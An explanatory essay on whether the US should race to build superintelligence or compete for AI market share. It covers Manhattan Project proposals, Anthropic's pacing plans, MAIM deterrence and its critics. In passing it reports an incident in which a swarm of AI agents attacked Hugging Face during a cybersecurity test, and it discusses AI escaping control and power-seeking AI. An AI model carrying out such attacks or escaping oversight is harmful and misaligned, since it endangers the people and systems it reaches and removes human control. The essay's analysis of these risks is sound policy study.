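# Should nations compete for AI market share or race to build superintelligence first?

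## What does it mean for a country to win in AI?

The United States and China are the main rivals in artificial intelligence (AI), and their companies build most of the world's leading systems. Both governments treat AI as a source of wealth and military strength, and officials, executives and analysts commonly describe the rivalry as a race. They disagree about where the race ends, or whether it ends at all. Some think the country that first builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, will win for good. A government that believes this has reason to concentrate money and talent on that goal and keep its results secret. Others see AI as an industry in which a country leads for as long as most of the world's users rely on its products, which gives a government reason to sell as much as it can to as many countries as will buy.

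### How companies build and deliver AI

Today's leading AI systems are models, programs whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model. A computer has the model predict how a passage of text continues, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After training on a large share of the text that people have put online, the model can write, translate and program. Further training rewards it for helpful answers and correctly solved problems. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. The developer pays for training before the model has any customers, while the cost of inference rises with each request.

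Models process text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. A page of English is several hundred tokens. Companies set prices per token, and analysts count tokens to measure how much people use a model.

Training and inference both use compute, the processing capacity on which AI runs, which comes mostly from specialised chips. A chip can't do both at once, so a developer with a limited supply has to divide it between training new models and serving customers. The two camps disagree over the same choice on a larger scale, with one wanting to use spare chips to reach superintelligence sooner and the other to serve more users. The two uses also support each other, since customers' payments buy more chips.

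The layers that deliver AI (energy, chips, data centres, models and applications) are known as the AI stack. Each layer depends on those beneath it, and a single product can use layers from several countries. Most Chinese models are designed to run on chips from the American company Nvidia, according to Alvin Graylin's essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, although Chinese firms are developing alternatives. A bank in Nairobi that runs a Chinese model on American chips is therefore a customer of both countries, at different layers.

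Some developers keep their weights private and sell access over the internet. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can then keep sensitive data on their own machines and need not pay the developer for each request, but the developer cannot see who is using the model or for what. Chinese developers have come to specialise in open-weight models. Graylin puts downloads of the Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, at more than 700 million, and counts over 180,000 models that others have derived from it. He also recounts how the maker of the American coding tool Cursor presented a model as its own work when it had adapted one from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

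Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence is AI well beyond that level. Companies and researchers have no agreed test for either. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or a military until it is in ordinary use. A hospital that buys access to a model has taken a first step, but diffusion is complete only when its doctors and clerks rely on the model in their daily work. A country can be strong in invention but slow in diffusion, or the reverse.

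### The race to a finish line

The view of AI as a race with a finish line assumes a chain of events. One country's laboratories build AI that can do AI research by itself, with each generation building the next, a process some strategists call intelligence recursion. Progress then speeds up, and a lead of some months grows into a gap that the nearest rival cannot close. The leader uses the resulting superintelligence for weapons, cyber operations and industry, and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states. If every step holds, second place is worth very little, and a large share of today's chatbot market is worth little except as a way to pay for research.

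People who accept this reasoning often look to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Manhattan Project model for AI is a single secret, state-led, heavily funded programme to build superintelligence before any rival does. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended something close to it, with AGI as the goal. Many supporters of the superintelligence race would instead leave the work to private laboratories and have the government protect their lead, for example by restricting China's access to advanced chips.

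Critics object that nobody can say where the finish line is. In July 2025, Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* contrasted the AI race with building a bomb before Hitler or landing a man on the moon, goals that anyone could recognise once a country had reached them. It added that no two companies define "smart" in the same way. Graylin goes further, arguing that there is no finish line because AI develops continuously along many dimensions and no single threshold makes whoever crosses it all-powerful.

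That objection is weaker than it looks. The finish-line argument requires only a lead that compounds, and a lead could compound even if no one agreed on when it began to. Evidence that rivals catch up quickly whatever the leader does would defeat the argument, and Graylin's stronger point is of this kind. He expects competitors to replicate AGI, as the Soviet Union replicated the atomic bomb four years after the United States first built it.

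### The contest for users

The rival view, that winning means gaining market share, has strongly influenced the White House since 2025. In September of that year, Sriram Krishnan, a former technology executive and venture capitalist who was then the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said at a conference that the administration's aim in the race was for most of the world to use the American stack of chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share", he said, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. Krishnan said this share mattered for economic dominance and national security. He suggested measuring it by counting the tokens that each country's products process, which is hard to do, particularly for Chinese products.

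Two months earlier the administration had published its main AI strategy, "Winning the Race: America's A.I. Action Plan". Its introduction argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will decide the standards used worldwide and gain both economically and militarily. An ecosystem here means the companies, developers and customers who build on a common set of products. These stakes depend on size, although the title suggests a finish line and the introduction also compares the contest with the space race, where the moon landing was the finish line.

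The reasoning is familiar from other industries. Developers write software for the platform that most customers already have, the new software attracts more customers, and businesses built on the platform find it costly to leave. The country whose firms own the platform earns the revenue and strongly influences the technical rules. It may also gain leverage over foreign governments that depend on the platform. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a similar point in March 2025 when he said that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world".

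Competition for AI market share has no fixed end. A firm can later lose the customers it has now, as phone and car makers often have, and several countries can do well at once. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, calls this a platform race and distinguishes it from three other kinds of competition: a simple race, won by the first to reach a goal; an arms race, which relies on secrecy and denying rivals access; and an innovation race, which has many rounds and many winners. He thinks the United States is focusing on the simple race and the arms race while China competes on platforms and innovation, where he sees more lasting value.

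Graylin's description of Washington is only partly right. Krishnan has publicly stated the market-share view, that a country leads in AI when most of the world's AI use runs on its products, and the Action Plan's sentence about ecosystems supports it. Graylin's description fits the labs that talk of reaching AGI first, and the officials who want to deny China the means to reach it, better than it fits the administration's own definition of success.

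Graylin also describes the disagreement as a Stag Hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. If one waits for the stag while the other hunts hares, the first gets nothing. In his view, the United States is waiting for the stag, superintelligence, while China catches hares in the form of AI for factories, hospitals and schools. He wants both countries to start with hares and pursue the stag together once they understand the dangers better. But the analogy assumes that neither country can build superintelligence alone, while those who believe in a finish line think one country can, and that it would then dominate.

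Suppose that in 2032 an American laboratory secretly completes the first superintelligence, while Chinese models answer most of the AI requests from businesses and governments in other countries. If winning means building superintelligence first, the United States has won, and China's larger customer base will soon stop mattering. Judged by market share, China leads, and the American system will begin to count when people use it.

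In practice the two goals overlap, and people who promote the race tend to treat them as one. Axios summarised their case as a single race for research breakthroughs, control of the technology's standards, and AGI or superintelligence. Even people who share the goal of a larger American market share can disagree about policy. At the conference where Krishnan spoke, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that selling American chips to China defeats that goal because the chips help to improve Chinese models. Krishnan answered that such sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which slows them down.

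### "Super Intelligence" and superintelligence

American statements about the AI race have been harder to interpret since autumn 2026, when the US government changed its name for the technology. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that AI should be renamed "Super Intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake. In a subsequent online poll of his followers, 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to that name over "superior intelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which made the name official.

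The phrase "super intelligence" already described hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across broad tasks, as Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) noted. The order instead uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for whatever a federal statute already defines as AI, meaning a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. That includes ordinary software such as spam filters.

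The order's practical reach is narrow. According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, a 2 October alert from the law firm Wiley, federal agencies must use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Statutes and existing regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording, and the order does not change which technologies federal law covers. *AI by any other name?*, by the privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey, points out that companies therefore face two terms for the same systems. The summary line above her article gives the new federal term as the single word "superintelligence", which shows how easily "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" are confused.

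The order also gave Kratsios 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", including any changes to the current statutory definition of AI. As of 5 December there was no public sign that he had done so, though he may have submitted a draft privately, since the order didn't require him to publish it. Until Congress acts, "Super Intelligence" officially still means AI in general.

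The effect is clearest on SI.gov, the website that the White House calls *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Its headline says that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. Under the order's definition of the phrase, the site describes a contest for the largest AI industry and makes no commitment to be first to superintelligence, but anyone who knows the older sense would take the headline as a pledge to build superintelligence before China does. The White House explains the stakes with a sentence from its July 2025 Action Plan, updated with the new initials: "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards". It has also renamed an order from the same month, which Ballotpedia lists under its original title, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", as "The American SI Stack".

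Whatever name a government uses, its idea of winning shows in the prize it describes and the policies it pays for.

| | Superintelligence race | Market-share view |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | A decisive strategic advantage over all other states | Revenue, influence over technical standards, and other countries' reliance on the leader's products |
| Finish line | The first superintelligence | None; a leader can lose its place at any time |
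| Measure of success | Lead over the nearest rival in the ability of the best models | Share of the world's AI use that runs on the country's stack |
| Typical policy | A secret state programme, or protection for private laboratories, with strict limits on chip sales to rivals | Export of the full stack, quick permits for data centres, and support for wide use at home |

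## Why do some strategists want a Manhattan Project for superintelligence?

Someone can believe that the first country to build superintelligence wins for good and still want private companies to do the building. The case for a state project needs more steps. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set most of them out in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that he published in June 2024. At its strongest the argument runs like this:

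1. AI systems can take over the work of AI research.
2. Once they do, they will fit a decade or more of progress into about a year.
3. The first state to reach superintelligence in this way gains a decisive strategic advantage.
4. A hostile state, most likely China, might get there first.
5. Private companies cannot secure such a system against foreign spies and saboteurs, and should not command it.
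6. Therefore the state must build it.

### From automated research to military dominance

The evidence that AI can take over AI research has grown a great deal since 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reported that, according to insiders, AI was writing up to half of their laboratory's code in February 2025. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI wrote most of the code at the major AI companies. In late November, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. Besides writing code, research involves choosing what to try and making sense of the results, so these reports describe automation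 that is well under way but incomplete.

The expected speed-up comes from copying automated researchers. Training a human researcher takes decades, but a company with one automated researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. Aschenbrenner, in *IV. The Project*, imagined a hundred million copies making a decade's advances in a year. This assumes that a shortage of researchers limits progress. If experiments are the main limit, extra researchers would help less, because experiments need compute.

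The same workforce could then develop weapons. Aschenbrenner thought it might make a century of military progress in less than ten years, and he used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but the American-led coalition had guided munitions, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, which he estimated put it 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his count, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He expected a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be just as decisive, and a lead of months to be enough if progress were very fast.

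He thought nuclear weapons would not protect a country that lost the race, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of decades can beat larger numbers, but it doesn't show that a one-year lead in superintelligence would be worth decades. That claim depends on superintelligence speeding up research. The coalition had also already built its better weapons and trained its troops to use them. Aschenbrenner addresses this by assuming that robots will automate factories too, so the military claim depends on industry as well as research.

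### The rival and the leak

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American laboratories were well ahead of Chinese ones, but he warned against relying on that lead. He argued that China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States and steal whatever else it needed. He thought better algorithms might soon be worth as much to American companies as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but only as long as the algorithms stayed secret. He also feared how a dictatorship would use superintelligence, both at home and abroad. Obedient robot police and soldiers would remove the threat of coups and uprisings, which have ended dictatorships in the past, so a ruling party could stay in power indefinitely.

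Some US officials describe the stakes in similar terms. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for the United States (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he added that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI Race*). People who want private laboratories to run the race can agree with both statements.

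The first argument for taking the work away from private laboratories is security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the company Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, former special forces operators and data-centre builders. They concluded that China's Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and wrote that "until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose". US intelligence agencies may not spy on American companies, so Beijing might learn of a breakthrough before Washington did.

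They also described how a laboratory could lose the race at the last moment. In their scenario, Chinese intelligence notices that the laboratory is close to superintelligence and steals what it needs to reproduce the work. Chinese agents then sabotage the laboratory in ways that Beijing can deny, while Chinese companies complete the work. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous interviews that outsiders can't check, but some comes from public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms.

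Their worries also apply to a government programme. American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, and an adversary could rig many of these for surveillance or sabotage. Factories in Taiwan make and package most AI chips. A national project that bought its equipment in the usual way could therefore give China hidden access to a highly sensitive site. Moving the supply chains to the United States would take years. Harris and Harris wanted a new data centre designed for security from the start, and a project that would also disrupt rival countries' efforts. They recommended many of their security measures whether or not a project goes ahead.

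The other argument against private companies is about who would control superintelligence. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner compared it with nuclear weapons, for which private firms make components but may not possess a finished weapon. He thought a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He said the special arrangements that laboratories had adopted to restrain their leaders had collapsed at the first test. He was apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back days later. The government is restrained by courts, elections and a military chain of command, which have lasted for centuries.

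He also argued that a merged project could be safer. Competing companies may all rush, because any that stops to check its systems falls behind. A merged project could use some of its lead to make the technology safe.

### What proponents would copy from the 1940s

The original Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The government's uranium committee took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, and a full-scale effort began only in December 1941, after British scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible.

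In 1942 the US Army put one officer, General Leslie Groves, in charge of the whole programme. He picked the sites and contractors and chose the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer to direct the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bomb. Huge plants in Tennessee and Washington State, many of them built and run by private contractors such as DuPont, produced the uranium and plutonium. Most workers knew only what their own jobs required, and few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. A Congressional Research Service study put spending in the peak year at about 0.4% of US GDP. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the B-29 bomber programme cost more.

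He would keep the Manhattan Project's aim of beating an enemy to the weapon, its single chain of command and its secure site, which would house a few hundred core researchers. He would drop the secrecy towards Congress, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials. He pictured a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the Pentagon, much like the military's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and did not expect the government to nationalise the laboratories outright. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join, and other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Companies could sell civilian products once the danger had passed.

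A Manhattan Project for superintelligence would cost far more than the original. A programme that took 0.4% of today's GDP would cost roughly $125 billion a year, and Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions on chips and power.

He presented all this more as a forecast than a recommendation. He thought a government project would be under way by 2028 at the latest, whatever anyone wanted, so the useful question was whether it would start early enough to be competent. As of December 2026, the US government had launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science, and a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", but had not announced a project like the one he described.

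### What the Commission asked Congress to do

The proposal reached Congress in November 2024 in the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The Commission urged Congress to set up and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition goes well beyond the usual meaning of AGI and is close to superintelligence.

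The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, along with the money to pay for them. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority level, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others.

In its details, the recommendation looks more like defence procurement on a very large scale than the "Manhattan Project for AGI" that Harris and Harris say it calls for. It keeps the original project's goal of being first and its priority over other buyers. But neither step merges the laboratories or moves their researchers to a secret site, and the recommendation does not put a general in charge.

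### Keeping a lead without a state project

Anthropic also wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead, but with private companies doing the work. It argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that they already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Testifying for the company, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that if senators remembered one thing, it should be about access to advanced AI chips.

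Amodei, who runs the company, has tried to combine this with a call to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he gave two reasons for slower progress. One was that AI had begun to build its successors, which he calls recursive self-improvement and others call intelligence recursion. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. He thought a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek an arrangement with authoritarian states, as far as they can verify one.

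Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, in a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. He argued that if they slowed more than that, the Chinese projects would pull ahead and then either lose control of their systems or be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he had called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down by itself.

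Under this scheme, if American laboratories are nine months ahead of Chinese ones, together they could take up to nine extra months for testing without falling behind. Delaying China would give them more time. That is why the same essay that proposes an industry slowdown also calls on Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In Anthropic's optimistic scenario, with such measures in place, the United States has a lead of 12 to 24 months, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. Washington also promotes exports of American AI infrastructure in that scenario, an idea taken from the market-share view.

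Aschenbrenner had the same idea in 2024, when he wrote of "cashing in" part of a lead to get safety right. In his version, a government project would decide when to do so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he said, authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help develop later ones. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down alone is therefore likely to lose its place to an American competitor long before China catches up, so the national lead does not help it unless its competitors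 slow down too.

That is why he wants a law. It would impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The government could also block training runs as well as product launches, according to Parekh's second post, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Private companies would still build the AI.

The plan has drawn criticism from several sides. China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. This is a real difficulty for the plan, because its last step requires that cooperation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is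 far enough ahead to take precautions, but argues that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and spurring others to do the same.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The case for a crash programme depends on the claim that superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage. Without that claim, a government would still have reasons to fund AI, much as it funds aircraft or chips, but no reason for a crash programme. The two claims about automated research matter mainly because they support this one, by explaining how a lead of months could grow into the equivalent of decades. The threat from a hostile state is the reason to hurry, since with no serious rival it would be sensible to build slowly and check everything.

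These arguments do not establish who should build superintelligence. Amodei accepts that AI is starting to build AI, that a Chinese lead could mean military domination, and that democracies must stay ahead, yet he wants private laboratories to do the work under public rules. The case for a state project depends on the further claim that companies can neither secure nor command superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thought security alone was enough to justify a state project, but that holds only if the project would keep secrets better than companies could with the government's help. Better security does less to address the objection to private command, though a law that let the government halt a training run would address part of it.

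The argument also has two premises that its supporters seldom state. The first is that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Harris and Harris admit that this may be false. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, finds the same gap in Amodei, who warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. The second is that an American crash programme would not much change China's own plans or its willingness to attack or sabotage the project.

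## Why might a Manhattan Project for superintelligence fail or backfire?

Critics of a crash programme doubt its two unstated assumptions, about control and about China's response. Some go further and argue that the same qualities that make superintelligence worth racing for make the race too dangerous. Others think the atomic bomb is the wrong precedent for a technology that companies developed to sell and the public already uses.

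### Rivals may not wait

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper on AI and national security. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. Like Aschenbrenner, they think a state that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate them. They conclude that its rivals would therefore try to stop it. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they asked readers to suppose that Beijing had overtaken the American laboratories and was close to AI that improves itself, a situation in which few people would expect Washington to do nothing.

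*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a strategy with three parts. Deterrence means that great powers keep one another from bidding for dominance by threatening to disrupt any project that attempts it. Nonproliferation means keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, for example by tracking advanced chips and guarding model weights. Competitiveness means building national strength in less provocative ways, such as making chips at home and supplying the armed forces with drones. A government could adopt nonproliferation and competitiveness even if it thought deterrence would fail.

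The paper includes a diagram of what might follow if the United States launched a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. The outcome depends on whether China disables the project, whether the United States outpaces China, whether it keeps control of an intelligence recursion, and whether the recursion produces superintelligence or a superweapon. The United States gains a monopoly only if all four steps go its way. If the project avoids sabotage, stays ahead and remains under control but never reaches superintelligence, the balance of power hardly changes, yet China still treats the attempt as a grave escalation. The paper describes extreme escalation as the typical outcome and human extinction as the worst. The diagram doesn't show how likely each branch is, but if each of the four steps had an 80% chance of going well, all four would do so only 41% of the time.

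A state that races to build superintelligence may provoke its rivals to sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM it disrupts a rival's project before the project succeeds, by means that range from covert interference to physical attack. The paper argues that the largest AI projects are vulnerable because they need expensive data centres that are hard to hide. It recommends that governments make the standoff more predictable by discussing which projects they would regard as threats, escalating in steps, and allowing inspections.

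Critics have challenged almost every part of this scheme. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), compare it with nuclear deterrence, where everyone knows what an attack is, can see it coming and can expect retaliation to succeed. AI, by contrast, improves in small steps, and a rival might never see one large enough to justify a crisis. Even a rival that could see a data centre might not be able to tell how dangerous the models inside were. Sabotage might also fail, or only delay the project until its owner rebuilt.

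Sabotage would also risk escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders considering sabotage would have to weigh that threat, and might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

*Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, argues that a state trying to deter others must communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to imposing costs on anyone who crosses it. Abecassis thinks Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in its original form does neither well enough. He also warns that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond.

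Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the red line is recursive AI self-improvement itself, which they expect to take months or years. They also think a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how devastating, and no rival has brought down the power grid. That is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. The automation of AI research has also been gradual so far, with no obvious day when Beijing could have said that Americans had crossed a line.

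Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, argue that a state that stops its project in response to a threat loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that carrying on would at least force the state to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

None of this justifies a crash programme. A threat too vague to deter a rival could still lead to an attack, perhaps a mistaken one. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to superintelligence.

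Supporters of the programme have a stronger argument, that rivals would not dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and conceals its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed rules. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also doubt that rivals would start a preventive war. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless would be an extraordinary step. But they think a government that saw an intelligence explosion under way might accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. The danger of attack would thus be greatest as the project neared success. If Congress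 publicly funded a race to AGI, as the US-China Commission proposed, the research would also look more threatening than a company's.

Two of the RAND critics have since worked on alternatives to threats of sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when a force that could survive an attack did not need to fire first. They propose making the American AI industry more resilient, so that it could keep operating through a conflict and attacking it would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the two powers. Such measures would help most if the first superintelligence gave its owner a large advantage that its rival could survive, but resilience would not save the loser if the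 advantage were decisive.

### The assumptions that defeat themselves

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument all the assumptions that make the race look rational, then examine what else those assumptions imply.

Katzke and Futerman start by assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. This requires military capability to jump suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement or intervene before the leader pulled away. The new weapons must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because the United States would not have a decisive advantage over a country that could still destroy its cities. Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments are rational, care above all about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean, since a government without that understanding would have no reason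 to race.

A well-informed government would then see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might risk a limited war to stop it. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack. It might not grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might keep its project secret, but its data centres, energy use and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be very close, leaving no time to spare for safety. Espionage creates a similar dilemma, because China keeps up if its spies succeed and has more reason to attack if they fail.

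If superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous and more likely. A system able to overwhelm the world's armies would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Such an advantage is most plausible if AI improves extremely fast, which would leave little time to adapt control methods to each new generation. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall, and claim only that anyone who believes in a decisive advantage should expect the risk to be higher.

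Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of superintelligence, the few people who commanded it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. Aschenbrenner trusts courts, elections and the chain of command to prevent this, but existing nuclear law gives little reason for confidence in those restraints. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the American president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons. Some members of Congress want to limit that power, most Americans are uncomfortable with it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Gibbons has a similar worry about the heads of AI companies, who individually decide whether to release models that could harm millions of people. Moving superintelligence from a company to the state would not necessarily divide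 that power among more people.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. This is the same game as the Stag Hunt that Graylin uses, except that the stag is now mutual restraint. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If the chance that the rival holds back is *q*, holding back earns 10*q* points on average, and racing earns 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is more than one in nine, so a little trust is enough.

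The result depends heavily on what a country gains by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, each country would need to be more than 50% sure of the other's restraint before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. People who want a crash programme in effect value an American victory at more than 10 points, because they expect it to secure democracy and peace. Katzke and Futerman value it much lower, because they count the dangers of war, loss of control and domestic tyranny.

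Katzke and Futerman think inspections could supply the trust. States often reject arms control because monitoring that is close enough to catch cheats would also reveal military secrets. Ordinary AI has this problem because its civilian and military uses look alike. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish, since it would run in enormous data centres that satellites could see and inspectors could visit. They concede that this would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. By 2026 the distinction also looked doubtful because the companies automating AI research also served the public, and they divided their chips between the two.

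A supporter of the race could also hold weaker versions of these assumptions, thinking a decisive advantage only fairly likely and expecting Chinese leaders to recognise its importance late. An early American lead would then be insurance against the time when they did. That position is reasonable, and Katzke and Futerman's dilemma has less force against it. But it favours quiet progress over a publicly declared race, which would do more than anything else to alert Beijing.

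### The risk of losing control

Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the project's work in Chicago, later discussed the danger with the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if calculations had put the chance of disaster above about three in a million, and that he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to gamble with the survival of humanity. Hans Bethe, who led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, later insisted that the danger had never been real. The scientists could at least check, because they knew enough about nuclear reactions to calculate whether the fire would spread.

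Nobody can do the same calculation for superintelligence, but the estimates people offer are far higher than three in a million. Katzke and Futerman use a 10% chance of losing control in one illustration, which is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher. Such an AI would not necessarily escape or kill anyone, and expert surveys are a poor substitute for measurement. But even a thousandth of either probability would be well above Compton's limit.

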